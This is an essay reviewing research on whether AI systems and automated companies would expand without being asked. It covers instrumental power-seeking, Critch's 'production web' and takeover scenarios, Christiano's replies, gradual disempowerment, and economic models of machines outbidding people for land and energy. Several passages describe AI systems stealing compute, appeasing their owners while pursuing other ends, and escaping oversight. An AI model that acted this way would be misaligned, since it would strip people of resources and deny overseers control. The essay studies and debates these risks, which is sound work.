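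Some people reply that a superintelligence could acquire resources at little cost. Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so the reply assumes something about the desires of Sia, his hypothetical superintelligence, which were supposed to be unknown. His answer is only partly convincing. Whatever a system wants, better engineering can reduce the steel, energy and months that go into a factory, leaving more for other purposes. But the factory would still take some resources and time, and building it would delay a simple task like fetching milk.

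Thorstad draws the same distinction and adds that agents usually have several goals. Money would help him with many things, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. He argues that showing AI will disempower humanity requires showing that many AI systems would want power strongly enough to pursue it even when doing so harms other things they care about. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about states, which seek power without destroying every competitor.

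The theorem about Δ shows that a little concern for people may not be enough to protect their resources. It does not prove that greater concern would protect them, and in the toy world the agent rearranges even the regions it values. An unrequested expansion is also much less drastic than the catastrophe Thorstad has in mind. An AI system that would never harm a town might still buy a copper deposit without being asked, since the purchase is legal and the harm to each person is small.

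Thorstad also objects that these arguments assume AI systems could be wise enough to overpower humanity yet overlook why they shouldn't. He points out that existing systems can already reproduce many human moral judgements. A system able to run a fab would surely understand that nobody had asked for one. But Omohundro's robot could understand this too and still act only on its goal of winning at chess. Thorstad accepts that understanding and motivation are different, and asks for evidence that AI systems would lack the motivation to act on what they understand. The theorems cannot provide this evidence, because they take the agent's goal as given.

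Recent work tends to make the claim conditional. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) write that resources or continued operation could become valuable to a system as a means to other goals, depending on the system and its operating constraints, but that not every capable AI must seek power. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds at least some truth in the claim that power is useful for many goals, but thinks the claim may have limited use for prediction. Both papers are more cautious than Omohundro's original claim about systems of any design, and both allow that many AI systems might never want a factory.

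### Steal, rent, buy or make

An AI system that does want more computing power can usually get it without making chips. Thompson expects even an AI with strange goals to choose the cheapest way to reach them, and building a chip factory rarely is.

| How the AI gets computing power | When the computers start work | What limits the supply |
|---|---|---|
| Steal it | As soon as a break-in succeeds | The owners may notice and take their machines back |
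| Rent it | Almost at once, if there is spare capacity | Price, and the owner's power to end the contract |
| Buy chips | After delivery, once a hall and electricity are ready | How many chips other companies will sell |
| Make chips | After three to five years for the fab alone | Money, machines, know-how and the rest of the chip supply chain |

The three to five years are the estimate from the dnhkng blog. Let B be this build time and K the cost of the fab. Let T be the goal's horizon, the time during which more computing can still help. Finally, let v be the yearly value of the fab's chips, after running costs, over and above what the cheapest alternative would provide. If the AI cares equally about every year within its horizon, building pays only when

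(T − B) × v > K

A two-week task fails this test whatever the other numbers are. A fab that took only three years to build would be finished about 154 weeks after the deadline, so it would be useless for the task even if it were free. If the task needed 1,000 GPU-weeks of work, the system could rent 500 GPUs for two weeks instead.

The result can be different for an open-ended goal, such as calculating as many digits of π as possible. A fab that costs $30 billion, the middle of the blog's range, and opens after four years would repay its cost five years after opening if its chips were worth $6 billion a year more to the goal than the next best option. The $6 billion is only an illustration. The AI would therefore need a planning horizon longer than nine years to gain from building the fab. A project with a five-year deadline would get one year's benefit and lose most of the money.

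Impatience makes building less attractive. Suppose the fab runs for 20 years and the first year's benefit arrives at the end of year five. For an agent that values each year 5% less than the one before, the benefits are worth about $60 billion at the start, twice the cost. At 10% they are worth $31 billion and barely cover it. At 20% they are worth less than $10 billion. A risk of losing the fab has the same effect, so if there were a 20% chance each year that people would close the site, even a perfectly patient AI would do better not to build it.

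The value v also depends on whether more computing keeps helping. With some goals, each doubling of computing power brings the same gain. The first doubling takes one extra unit of hardware and the tenth takes 512, so eventually another fab is not worth building, even with endless time. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2018) includes this kind of limit in an economic model. Its paperclip-making AI invests in better technology until one more unit of resources put in brings back only one more unit. This limit is harder to apply to an AI that computes digits of π, because twice the computing gives almost twice as many digits.

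An AI gains little from having its own fab as long as other companies will sell it enough chips at a reasonable price. It gains more if they refuse to supply it, or if it wants more chips than all of them can make. Even then, an AI with money could pay an existing chipmaker in advance to expand. It would get the extra capacity and the experienced engineers without having to run the plant, though it might still be an expansion that no person had asked for.

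The argument therefore supports building a fab only in a fairly narrow set of cases. The AI needs a goal that extends about a decade ahead and keeps benefiting from more computing, a demand that the market won't meet, and a good chance of keeping the plant. An AI that also had to open its own copper mine would need to look further ahead, because mines take an average of 17 years to go from discovery to production. Faster construction would shorten both time horizons.

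However, a system given only short tasks can still have long-term goals. A system that does one two-week job after another could have learned to care about its performance on all future jobs. It would finish each job on time and still have a long-term use for more chips.

### Successors and suppliers

An AI system that set out to build an industry would probably have to delegate, and Gans thinks this could restrain it. He considers an AI whose goal is to make paperclips. He assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining the power to seize other people's resources requires a specialist in gaining power. Once active, the specialist would be stronger than the paperclip AI and could keep everything for itself, leaving the paperclip AI unable to make any paperclips. The paperclip AI faces the same control problem as people do, and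 it never switches the specialist on because it foresees this outcome.

Gans considers two replies. The first is that a superintelligent AI might give its successor a better-written goal than people could, such as gathering resources and handing them over. Gans doubts that this would work, because the successor could never be certain it had finished and might keep accumulating power just in case. The second is that an AI might improve itself without creating a separate successor, and keep its original goal. The restraint would then disappear, but Gans leaves open whether such an AI is possible. Thompson assumes that a superintelligence could control its subordinates. An AI that could run many copies of itself, all with the same goal for the world, would have less reason to fear betrayal than the one in Gans's model.

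Even if Gans is right that self-regulating AIs would get all their resources through voluntary trade rather than seizure, one of them could still buy a mine and order a chip factory. He concludes that its existence could not leave people worse off, but this overlooks anyone who has to pay more for copper as a result.

Other critics argue that trade would keep AI systems peaceful, because cooperation is also useful for almost any goal. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that an agent indifferent to people will trade only while trade brings in more than force would. Thompson accepts that condition and works out when it would hold. If punishing theft would hurt people less than the theft itself does, their threat is credible and the AI buys what it needs. If the AI is too strong to punish, it may still hold back, because people who lose everything will produce less next year.

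Let S be what the AI gets in the first year by stealing everything, s what it gets in each later year, and T* what it could take every year as a moderate tax. Let δ be the value it places on next year relative to this one. Taxing is at least as good as stealing when

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T*

With invented values of 100 for S, 20 for s and 60 for T*, the AI prefers taxing if δ is at least 0.5. The fab in the earlier example needed a δ of about 0.9. On these numbers, an AI patient enough to build a fab would also be patient enough to leave its human suppliers in business. Thompson thinks a digital mind with no natural lifespan would probably be patient.

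This protection lasts only while the AI gains from what people produce. Thompson argues that it would still gain even if it were better at everything, because its own time would be worth more on harder problems. That gives it a reason to let people keep their work, but a weaker reason to let them keep land that would yield more under solar panels. A self-sufficient AI would have less to lose by taking that land.

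Some safety researchers have proposed building AI systems that care only about the near future. Thompson warns that this could backfire, because a powerful AI that doesn't care about next year has less reason to hold back now. Such an AI would have no reason to build a chip factory, but it may be more inclined to steal existing chips.

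## 2016 to 2025: how automated companies could stop serving people

Ordinary business decisions could also lead to an unrequested expansion, even if no AI system set out to gather resources. This could happen if companies replaced their workers, managers and investors with software until they traded mostly with one another.

### An economy that sells to itself

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, described this possibility in *Ascended Economy?* (2016). He begins with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor wants to improve the world, the workers have families to support, the chief executive wants a yacht, and the shareholders are saving for retirement. A mother buys one of the cars to take her child to football practice. The company exists to make a profit, but each of these people connects it to something other than profit.

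Alexander then removes the people. An algorithm designs the batteries, robots build them, and a program runs the business. Each change makes the company more profitable. A software-run investment fund buys the shares, and the company starts making batteries for lorries that carry raw materials. If this happened everywhere, the economy would show all the usual signs of growth while automated banks lent to automated companies, which would open mines, build railways and turn the materials into more robots.

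In his simplest example, one company buys steel and makes mining robots, and another buys mining robots and makes steel. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot takes 10 tonnes of steel to build and produces 15 tonnes before it wears out. Two robots then produce enough steel for three new ones, so the number of robots grows by half in each robot lifetime without any outside customer. If a robot produced only 8 tonnes, the number of robots would fall. In von Neumann's terms, the growth factor is 1.5 in the first case and 0.8 in the second.

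A real loop would be much larger, because the robots would need processors that a steel company cannot make. Alexander acknowledges that he does not understand the economy well enough to know whether a self-sustaining loop could form. It might not, he writes, because nobody has a reason to pay for a loop that serves no one. The first companies have to sell to people, the next can sell to those companies, and so on, so every company should serve people at least indirectly.

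An economy that doesn't serve people could form by accident. Alexander mentions two pricing algorithms that together raised the price of a book on fly genetics to more than $20 million. He also worries about long chains of suppliers in which each company departs slightly from what its customer wants. If each company preserved 99% of the purpose passed to it, about 37% of the original would remain after a hundred companies. This assumes the departures never cancel out. A customer who noticed one could also change supplier.

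People would also own the companies, directly or through other companies, so the profits should eventually reach them. An automated organisation with goals of its own would have influence only in proportion to its money. Alexander imagines a philanthropist who sets up a self-running charity for mathematical research. If the charity held 0.1% of the money, the other 99.9% would still follow human preferences.

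However, he expects automated companies to be hard to regulate. If a government banned a ride-hailing company, a programmer could release an app that took payment in cryptocurrency and rented its own computing power, and officials would have to arrest every driver and passenger to stop it. This argument applies less well to heavy industry, because a copper mine has a fixed location that inspectors can visit.

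Alexander did not expect this to happen, because he thought superintelligent AI would probably emerge in a laboratory before anyone could build an economy around it. One reader objected that billions of consumers would slow the change, since the economy could be automated only as fast as people put AI systems in charge.

### The production web, stage by stage

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), Andrew Critch proposed a sequence of steps by which people might lose control of such an economy. "Multipolar" means that many companies or AI systems have power, rather than one.

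In the first version of his story, competing technology companies sell software that analyzes a company's cash flow, work and staff communications, then recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can direct their staff without them. Companies that keep human managers fall behind, so even reluctant companies come under pressure to automate.

The most automated companies negotiate fastest and increasingly trade with one another, forming the production web. They include suppliers of materials, property, construction and utilities, and manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything given materials, a site, some 3D printers and electricity. One company adapts the management software to do engineering, including work on the software itself. Within a few years, software and robots replace most of the remaining workers, who leave with generous payments.

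To make "almost anything," the production web would have to be able to produce advanced processors. Until it could, it would depend on outside chipmakers, who could refuse to sell.

At first, people benefit from the production web, which sells them large quantities of very cheap goods. But banks are too slow for the companies' dealings with one another, so the companies switch to digital currencies. Auditors lose the record of ordinary payments and can learn little from the accounts. In another version, the banks automate too, and regulators demand detailed reports. The companies are drawn to countries with looser rules, whose economies then boom, while stricter countries relax their rules or lose influence.

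Company directors then become unable to tell whether their companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. A company that serves people sells cheap goods because people want them, while one that appeases people sells the same goods to avoid interference and would stop if nobody could interfere. Sales look the same in either case. The directors also cannot easily take the matter to court, because courts look for harm to consumers in competition cases and these consumers are getting bargains.

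People eventually agree that the companies' goals are incompatible with human survival. By then the companies have defended their sites, and people depend on the companies for basic needs. The companies use up or destroy resources that people need and machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, until nobody can survive. Water is a questionable example because chip factories need it too, although they could purify water that people cannot drink.

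Critch calls a pattern a "robust agent-agnostic process" if it continues no matter who carries out each step. He compares it to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the rest keep going, and it hardly matters who leads. In one version of the production web, AI replaces engineers before managers, but competition still pushes companies towards full automation. Shutting down one company would change little, because another could take over its orders. Critch therefore wants to reduce the competitive pressure as well as give AI systems goals that protect people.

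In Critch's fastest version, software-run organisations trade in a new digital currency. Within six months, they hire mining and construction companies to supply and build large, well-defended facilities. In the second year, three of the organisations start covering the Earth with factories that mine materials and make more factories. Each factory takes about six hours to assemble and produces five more a day until its resources run out. Without that limit, one factory would become about 60 million in ten days. Critch takes no position on how fast events could really move. A single chip factory now takes years to build.

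### Christiano's objection

In the discussion that followed, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, asked why the companies in the story would try to maximise production if their AI managers were aligned with the shareholders, meaning they did what the shareholders wanted. An aligned company would also automate fully, trade with the others and produce as efficiently as possible, but its shareholders would still own the proceeds and could spend them as they liked. Competition can explain why companies invest heavily, but not why the owners would never get anything back.

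Christiano argued that if food or oxygen ran short, an aligned AI would work as hard to secure them as it had worked to build factories. An aligned chief executive that saw a disaster coming would warn the board. In his view, the story is dangerous because its AI systems know they could do better for their owners and do not care.

Companies that care about people might lose out to companies that reinvest everything, but Christiano thought this would happen very slowly. He estimated that if owners on average reinvest 99% of their income and one family reinvests 95%, the family's share would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold, or about 13 doublings.

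The family's share falls less if reinvested money earns the same return throughout. The family's wealth then grows at 95/99, or about 96%, of the average rate. When average wealth has multiplied by 10,000, the family's has multiplied by about 6,900 (10,000 to the power of 95/99), so its share has fallen by about a third. For the share to halve, the economy would have to grow roughly 28-million-fold.

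More generally, if the economy grows by a factor G and an owner's wealth grows at a fraction g of the average rate, the owner keeps this fraction of the original share:

G^(g − 1)

| Owner's growth rate as a share of the average | Fraction of original share left after 10,000-fold growth | Growth in the owner's own wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 96% | 69% | 6,900-fold |
| 90% | 40% | 4,000-fold |
| 75% | 10% | 1,000-fold |
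| 50% | 1% | 100-fold |
| 25% | 0.1% | 10-fold |

The bottom row is close to what would happen if people kept saving at today's rate. Christiano estimated global savings at about 25% of income, compared with nearly 100% for a company interested only in power. On these assumptions, people would become ten times richer but lose almost all their influence over what the economy builds. The example leaves out people who start with nothing. Christiano noted that taxes usually move far more wealth from high savers to low savers than his example requires, and that war can redistribute wealth faster than any difference in saving.

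He argues more broadly that looking after people would cost a large economy very little. If the economy grew 10,000-fold, giving people the equivalent of today's entire output would take 0.01% of what it produced. Whether that would buy them enough land and energy depends on how much demand from machines raised the prices.

Carl Shulman, another participant, argued that governments would step in. The United States, its NATO allies and Japan then had combined economies worth more than $40 trillion, and China's was worth more than $14 trillion, out of a world total above $130 trillion. These powers already regulate companies for reasons much less serious than human extinction. If their AI advisers honestly warned them, their leaders would have strong reason to act. Few enough governments would be involved for an agreement to be feasible. Shulman added that this could change if AI allowed small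 companies or countries to match the great powers.

### Boards that give up oversight to keep pace

Critch agreed that supporting people would take few resources in the long run. He worried more about the early years, when companies and countries that neglect human values might gain enough advantage to set the terms for everyone else.

Critch described how this could happen in a company whose automated chief executive starts out well aligned. At first the AI meets the board regularly to check that its decisions are what the directors want. The board then decides that these meetings are slowing the company down and tells the AI to act without them. The AI may warn that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, but the board goes ahead. Every board would like all the others to slow down, but they fail to agree on it, and Critch suggested that competition law may be part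 of the reason.

The same formula gives the share of the economy a company would lose through such oversight. If meetings reduced its growth rate by 5%, it would keep 63% of its original share after the economy grew 10,000-fold, but only 1% of it if meetings halved its growth rate. A board might reasonably accept the first loss, but few would accept the second unless their competitors had to accept the same oversight.

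Critch also objected to treating alignment as something a system either has or lacks. If an AI made a million decisions, each with a one in 10,000 chance of going against its owners' wishes, about a hundred would be expected to do so. Owners who still met the AI regularly could correct most of them, but without those meetings the errors could add up.

Christiano replied that an AI which keeps its owners happy from day to day while moving further from what they really want is a standard example of misalignment. He argued that researchers should therefore work on making such systems do what people want. Critch thought technology companies would already have strong reasons to do this, and that an additional researcher could do more good by helping companies and governments reach agreements.

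Critch and Christiano also disagreed about whether production-focused companies would cooperate better than everyone else. Critch suggested that groups with simple, shared values might find it easier to reach agreements. Christiano asked for an example, and argued that a US manufacturer would lose money by giving its methods to Chinese competitors, while one that sold them would do better and also benefit the United States. Critch answered that automated companies would be faster and more creative negotiators, so two monopolies might agree to charge each other less. This is plausible, but companies aligned with their owners could make the same deal.

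One participant thought the disagreement might depend on how much work a check takes. If a small team can check an AI in a couple of days, a system that drifts between checks is only slightly misaligned at first, and governments could require every company to do the checks. If a check takes a large part of the effort that went into training the AI, making systems more reliable from the start becomes more important. Neither side had measurements to settle this, since no company then had an automated chief executive.

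### Industrial dehumanization

In the 2021 exchange, Critch put the chance of human extinction this century through competition of this kind at 10% or more, and the chance of a takeover by a single power at about 3%. He gave much higher figures in *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), where he described "industrial dehumanization", the gradual automation of enough industries to sustain an economy without people.

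Critch gave an 80% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most work people can do, would arrive by the end of 2029. He gave a 35% chance that people would lose control of one of the first AGI systems and die out as a result. He gave another 50% chance that they would survive this but gradually give up control of the Earth and die out through pollution, resource depletion or war, which brought the total chance of extinction to 85%. He placed four fifths of that 50%, or 40 percentage points, between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying between 2040 and 2050. A passage he quoted in the comments gives 44 instead of 40, but four fifths of 50 is 40.

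These figures imply a 77% chance that people would later die out through industrial dehumanization, even if they kept control of the first AGI systems. Critch presented the figures as personal forecasts and did not derive them from a model.

He divided the economy into a machine economy that can maintain machines (mining, materials, property, construction, utilities, manufacturing and freight) and a human economy that serves people (healthcare, farming, education, entertainment and environmental care). He expected the machine economy to grow at the expense of the human one.

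The 2024 account also answers part of Christiano's objection, because the AI systems might be obeying their owners. Critch expected 1% to 10% of people to accept machines as humanity's successors, whether from short-sightedness, dislike of humanity or attachment to AI. He called this attitude "successionism" and estimated that more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps 10%, held it. His evidence was conversations with hundreds of colleagues, who may not have been representative.

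A small group could dominate the economy this way only if caring for people slowed everyone else down substantially. Suppose successionists owned 5% of all wealth and everyone else's wealth grew 90% as fast as theirs. By the time the successionists' wealth had grown 10,000-fold, they would own about 12% of the total. If everyone else's wealth grew half as fast, the successionists would own about 84%.

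One commenter objected that technology powerful enough to replace all human industry would probably also let someone kill everyone quickly, by accident or on purpose, so the slow process would never have time to finish. Critch replied that his two probabilities covered separate outcomes, and that he counted any industrial takeover following a loss of control in the 35%. He agreed that extinction within the next decade would most likely come from losing control. His reply explains how the probabilities fit together, but it does not show that people would get through two decades of such technology without a faster catastrophe.

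Another commenter pointed out that people who strongly oppose human extinction hold most economic and political power, and said the difficulty would be getting them to agree that extinction was coming and what to do about it. AI could help with both. Critch proposes strengthening industries that serve people, so that those industries have the money and influence to defend human interests. He has a stake in this proposal because he co-founded a healthcare AI company. When asked how people could keep such influence if they had no economic, political or military power, he said they could not, and would have to keep some of that power.

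### Gradual disempowerment

Shulman's argument relies on governments that still answer to people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments could stop for the same reason companies could. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well today partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need human work. People receive about 60% of US economic output as payment for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of output. Someone who wants coffee can buy it because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages, and because the buyer earns wages too.

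If AI did the work, money would stop flowing mainly to workers, and companies would have less reason to supply what workers want. A state that taxed AI companies instead of wages would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies could also use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion, making it harder for people to use one institution to correct another. Even past governments that treated people terribly relied on them to run the country and tended to collapse if they could not meet basic needs, but an automated state might not depend on people in this way.

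Automated companies could stop serving people even if AI systems don't seek power or work together. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to automate because AI workers are easy to copy, can work without rest and face fewer regulations than human employees. Automation could speed up just because people expect it, since they would have less reason to train for jobs that might disappear.

They distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay wealthy through shares, redistribution or a basic income but control a shrinking part of the economy. Almost all economic activity might eventually go into building computing infrastructure and running calculations for purposes unrelated to people. The family that saves 25% of its income in the reworked example is in this position, because it becomes ten times richer but keeps only a thousandth of its former share. In absolute disempowerment,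 people can no longer afford necessities, perhaps because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

Kulveit and his colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent this. They also argue that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough. Christiano's objection still applies to part of their case, because owners could use aligned AI systems to coordinate, lobby governments and defend their interests. Such systems would help people without property much less, unless governments continue to tax and redistribute wealth.

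*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this scenario and a similar one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. It points out that gradual accounts share the assumption that AI will keep progressing without interruption while people slowly lose influence. If progress stalled while fabs still needed experienced engineers, those engineers could stop the supply of new processors by refusing to work. People would then keep some influence over the automated economy even if it no longer needed most other workers.

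### Whose interests a new mine would serve

Suppose an automated mining company opens a copper mine to supply an automated builder of chip factories, and no person ordered the mine or the factories. If Christiano is right and the companies' AI systems are aligned, the mine serves the shareholders. They have delegated more than investors do today, but they can still take the profits or tell the company to stop. The mine would then be an unrequested expansion only if the shareholders would have rejected it.

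In Critch's 2021 account, the mine serves the growth of whichever companies expand fastest. Those companies might pay shareholders dividends for years merely to appease them. In his 2024 account, the mine might serve a few owners who do not care what happens to everyone else. Kulveit and his colleagues raise the possibility that people could receive a comfortable income from the mine but have no say in how the copper is used.

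Dividends alone cannot show whose interests the mine serves. Stronger evidence would be the company obeying an order from shareholders or a government to abandon a profitable expansion, even though it could have carried on.

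## 2017 to 2026: how machine demand could price people out

An automated mining company can leave people with less copper or electricity just by buying at the market price, because its purchases can push that price beyond what other buyers can afford. This is a form of crowding out, in which one user's demand leaves less of a resource for others. The effect is strongest for a fixed factor, an input whose supply cannot grow quickly, such as land or, in the short run, electricity.

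### Who owns the energy

Suppose a region produces 100 units of energy a year, which sell for 1 each. People have 60 to spend and buy 60 units. Machine operators spend 40 and buy the rest. The operators' businesses then grow until the operators are spending 240 a year. Buyers now spend 300 in total on the same 100 units, so the price rises to 3. People's 60 now buys only 20 units, two thirds less than before, even though nobody has broken a contract.

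The result is very different if people own the energy supply. At a price of 3, the 100 units raise the people's income to 300. The 60 units they used before now cost 180, which they can easily afford. If they keep 60 units, the operators have only 40 to compete for and may bid the price up to 6, but that makes the people even richer.

More generally, let s be the share of the energy supply that people own and p the price. If they have no other income, they earn 100 × s × p, which buys

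(100 × s × p) ÷ p = 100 × s units

People who own 60% of the energy supply can always afford to use that 60%, however much the operators bid, because their income from it rises with the price. People who live on a fixed wage can buy less each time the price rises. Ownership therefore protects most people only if it is widely spread. If one person in ten owns all the power plants, that person becomes very rich, but the other nine can still afford only a third of the energy they used before.

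Higher prices also give companies a reason to build more power plants. If supply doubled to 200 units while total spending stayed at 300, the price would fall to 1.5, and people who owned nothing could buy 40 units. Supply would have to triple, to 300 units, to bring the price back to 1. How long supply could keep up with machine demand depends partly on physical limits such as land, sunlight and heat.

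### When machines do the same work as people

Machine demand affects people's incomes as well as the prices they pay. *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, by the economist Robin Hanson, presents an early growth model in which technology improves at a rate set outside the model and computers first take over the few jobs where their advantage is greatest. At this stage, wages rise because computers mostly make people more productive at the remaining jobs. Once computers do most jobs, wages can fall as fast as computer prices. The paper also finds that a rapidly growing population of machine minds would reduce what each mind consumes, even while the economy grew faster.

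Low wages need not make people poor. *What the Future Holds*, a blog post about a conversation with Hanson, reports that he expects wages to fall to subsistence level for both humans and robots, but thinks humans might still live well. They would need other income, such as rent or dividends.

Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, show how the outcome depends on which inputs can grow. In their model, an economy produces output Y from capital K, human labour H and machine labour M:

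Y = F(K, H + M)

Adding H and M assumes that machines can replace workers perfectly. The model also assumes that doubling every input doubles output, and that competition sets the wage at what one more worker would add to output.

The table shows the consequences in an invented example where output is the square root of capital multiplied by labour. The example starts with 100 units of capital and 100 workers. In the last row, a fixed 100 units of land replace capital.

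| Situation | Output | Human wages in total | Machine earnings | Income of capital or land owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No machines | 100 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 44 machines, same capital | 120 | 42 | 18 | 60 |
| 44 machines, capital grows to 144 | 144 | 50 | 22 | 72 |
| 9,900 machines, land fixed at 100 | 1,000 | 5 | 495 | 500 |

In the short run, the new machines make labour more plentiful and capital relatively scarce, so wages fall and the owners of capital gain. Korinek and Stiglitz prove that for a small addition of machine labour, the owners' gain exactly equals existing labour's loss.

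If investors can then build more capital, wages recover. In the third row, workers earn as much as they did at the start, although their share of output has dropped from half to about a third. Korinek and Stiglitz think this outcome would not be too bad for workers who care only about how much they earn, not how it compares with other people's income.

In the last row, output is ten times higher than at the start, but nobody can make more land, so wages have fallen by 90% and landowners' income has risen tenfold. Workers could lose even if production needed no land, because they need somewhere to live. Korinek and Stiglitz describe a city in which rich property owners take the best sites near the centre, leaving workers with cheaper housing and a longer commute.

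They also point out that a fixed factor such as land is easy to tax because the tax doesn't reduce its supply, whereas a tax on new factories discourages people from building them. In the last row, a 9% tax on the landowners' income would raise 45, enough to restore workers to their original 50 while still leaving the owners far richer than before. Taxing capital is harder, because the government would have to separate windfall gains on existing machinery from the returns that attract new investment.

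Korinek and Stiglitz set aside the political question of whether a government would impose such a tax. As Kulveit and his colleagues warned, a state might have less reason to impose one if it no longer depended on its workers.

A shortage of land would also change what inventors work on. Korinek and Stiglitz argue that if other inputs cannot easily replace land, innovation would eventually concentrate on using land more efficiently, and the pace of that innovation would set the economy's long-run growth rate. A fixed supply of land can therefore slow growth without stopping it. Trammell and Korinek's survey of growth models, *Economic growth under transformative AI*, also covers growth that speeds up until it meets limits such as land or energy.

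### Machines that absorb resources for themselves

So far, people or companies have owned the machines and collected their earnings. Korinek and Stiglitz consider what would happen if people did not, or could not, own advanced AI systems. They expect the early stages to look like ordinary prosperity. The AI systems would compete mainly for things that people have little direct use for, such as silicon, and people would gain from trading with the systems. As the systems multiplied, they would bid up the prices of land and energy too. The human population might then shrink without anyone starving, because more people would decide they couldn't afford the space and education they wanted for their children.

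Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, turns this into a formal model that treats people and machines alike. Both absorb resources to maintain themselves and multiply, and both supply labour. As he put it in Darden School of Business' *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, "Humans consume food and machines absorb electricity", but the economic function is the same. If each machine absorbs x units of resources, the amount of machine labour L changes from one period to the next as follows:

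next period's L = G(x) × L

Here G is a growth factor that depends on x. It equals 1 at the subsistence level s, where the population only replaces itself. In the simplest version, output depends on a fixed factor T, such as land or energy, and on the combined labour of humans (h) and machines (m), where A is the productivity of each:

Y = T^α × (AₕLₕ + AₘLₘ)^(1 − α)

Suppose machines multiply whenever another machine would produce more than its own upkeep, sₘ. They stop when it would produce exactly sₘ. A person produces Aₕ/Aₘ times as much as a machine, so the human wage w settles at

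w = sₘ × Aₕ/Aₘ

If a machine does the work of ten people and needs 2 units of resources a year, a person earns 0.2 units a year, and less as machines improve. Someone who needs 1 unit a year to survive cannot live on that wage, however large the economy has become.

People can still do well in this model if they receive the income from the fixed factor. At one extreme, people own the entire factor, machines get only their upkeep, and productive machines let more people live than could without them. At the other extreme, machines receive that income and produce only for other machines. Korinek uses this second case to reject the idea that an economy needs people to provide demand. Scott Alexander had wondered who would pay for an economy that serves no one. In the model, machines pay for it, because the energy they buy allows more machines to run.

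Improving machines eventually drive both human wages and human numbers towards zero, with three exceptions:

- People keep all the income from the fixed factor, and AI systems have no property rights.
- AI systems have no use for any of the fixed factors needed to make what people consume.
- AI systems need something that only human labour can help to make.

The second exception seems unlikely to apply, since people and machines both need energy. The third might protect people as long as chip factories depend on experienced engineers.

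The model does not explain why people would let machines own anything. In *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, Korinek (2018) suggests several ways machines could gain control of resources. They might start with some and save more patiently than people, or earn more because they are more productive. They might also use superior intelligence to get more than their share, or use force. He notes that a computer virus already absorbs resources outside the property system and that this doesn't require consciousness.

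An AI agent could also spend money it doesn't own. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, expect that within a decade, agents that carry out long, complex tasks with little human oversight may be at work across the economy. If an owner gave such an agent a large budget and stopped checking its purchases, the agent's bids would raise prices for other buyers as much as if the money were its own.

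In the talk *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)*, Korinek (2019) estimated how much of the US economy machines already absorbed. He counted investment as machine absorption and put it at $3.6 trillion a year in mid-2018, or 18% of output, compared with 68% for people's own consumption. He thought this was a severe underestimate, because companies record much of what machines use as ordinary business costs. But the figure measures what people spend on buildings and equipment, including new homes, and they expect to benefit from that spending, so it does not show how much of the economy serves machines' own ends.

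### Keeping a share that people cannot sell

Ownership can protect people only if they don't sell what they own, and Korinek and Stiglitz think many would be tempted to sell. An AI system might offer more for a field than any farmer could, because it would earn more from the land. People may also be less patient than machines. Korinek and Stiglitz suggest that people may have to be stopped from selling their share of fixed factors, such as land, to AI systems, which would create a kind of human "reservation". Because energy is used up, people would need permanent rights to a yearly supply or an income that rose with energy prices.

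In the earlier example, each of 60 people could have the right to one unit of energy a year. A person who sold this right for a single payment of 30 could buy ten years' worth of energy at a price of 3, but only five years' worth if the price rose to 6. A person who kept the right would get one unit every year at either price.

Such rights help only while AI systems respect them. Korinek and Stiglitz think people might keep control over systems only somewhat more intelligent than humans, for example by threatening to switch off their computers. If the gap were much larger, they say, people would be like a two-year-old trying to enforce property rights against adults.

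Thompson is more optimistic, even about a powerful AI with no long-term interest in people. Such an AI cannot steal goods that people have not yet made. If people refused to produce more than they needed to survive, a sufficiently patient AI might have to pay them in advance. This gives people some power over their future output, but much less over land, which already exists and can be taken.

### Can people still earn a living?

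People with no land or shares would have to rely on wages or public support. Smith (2024) argues in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* that they might keep well-paid jobs even if AI were better at everything. His argument rests on comparative advantage, the principle that a producer should do whatever requires giving up the least valuable alternative. He imagines a venture capitalist who types faster than his secretary but still employs the secretary, because typing would take time away from making deals.

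The same could apply to AI. In an example from *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, a certain amount of computing power can produce $1,000 of value by acting as a doctor for an hour, while a human doctor produces $200. But the same computing power could produce $2,000 by doing electrical engineering. Using it for medicine would waste $1,000, so it makes sense to leave that work to the human doctor.

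This works because computing power is scarce. Suppose instead that anyone could build and run another unit of it for $5 an hour. Companies would add more until its rental price fell to about $5. The AI doctor produces five times as much value as the human doctor, so a patient who could hire the AI for $5 would pay the human at most about $1. The human doctor would still have a comparative advantage in medicine, but if she needed $3 an hour to live, she could not survive on her pay.

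Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, replied in 2025 that wages could fall below subsistence in this way. If companies can keep adding AI workker while other inputs stay limited, one more human worker adds very little to output and so can't earn much. In the last row of the earlier table, the economy grows enormously, but each person's wage falls from 0.5 to 0.05. *Why I'm worried about job loss* makes the related point that comparative advantage does not determine wages, the number of jobs or who receives the gains.

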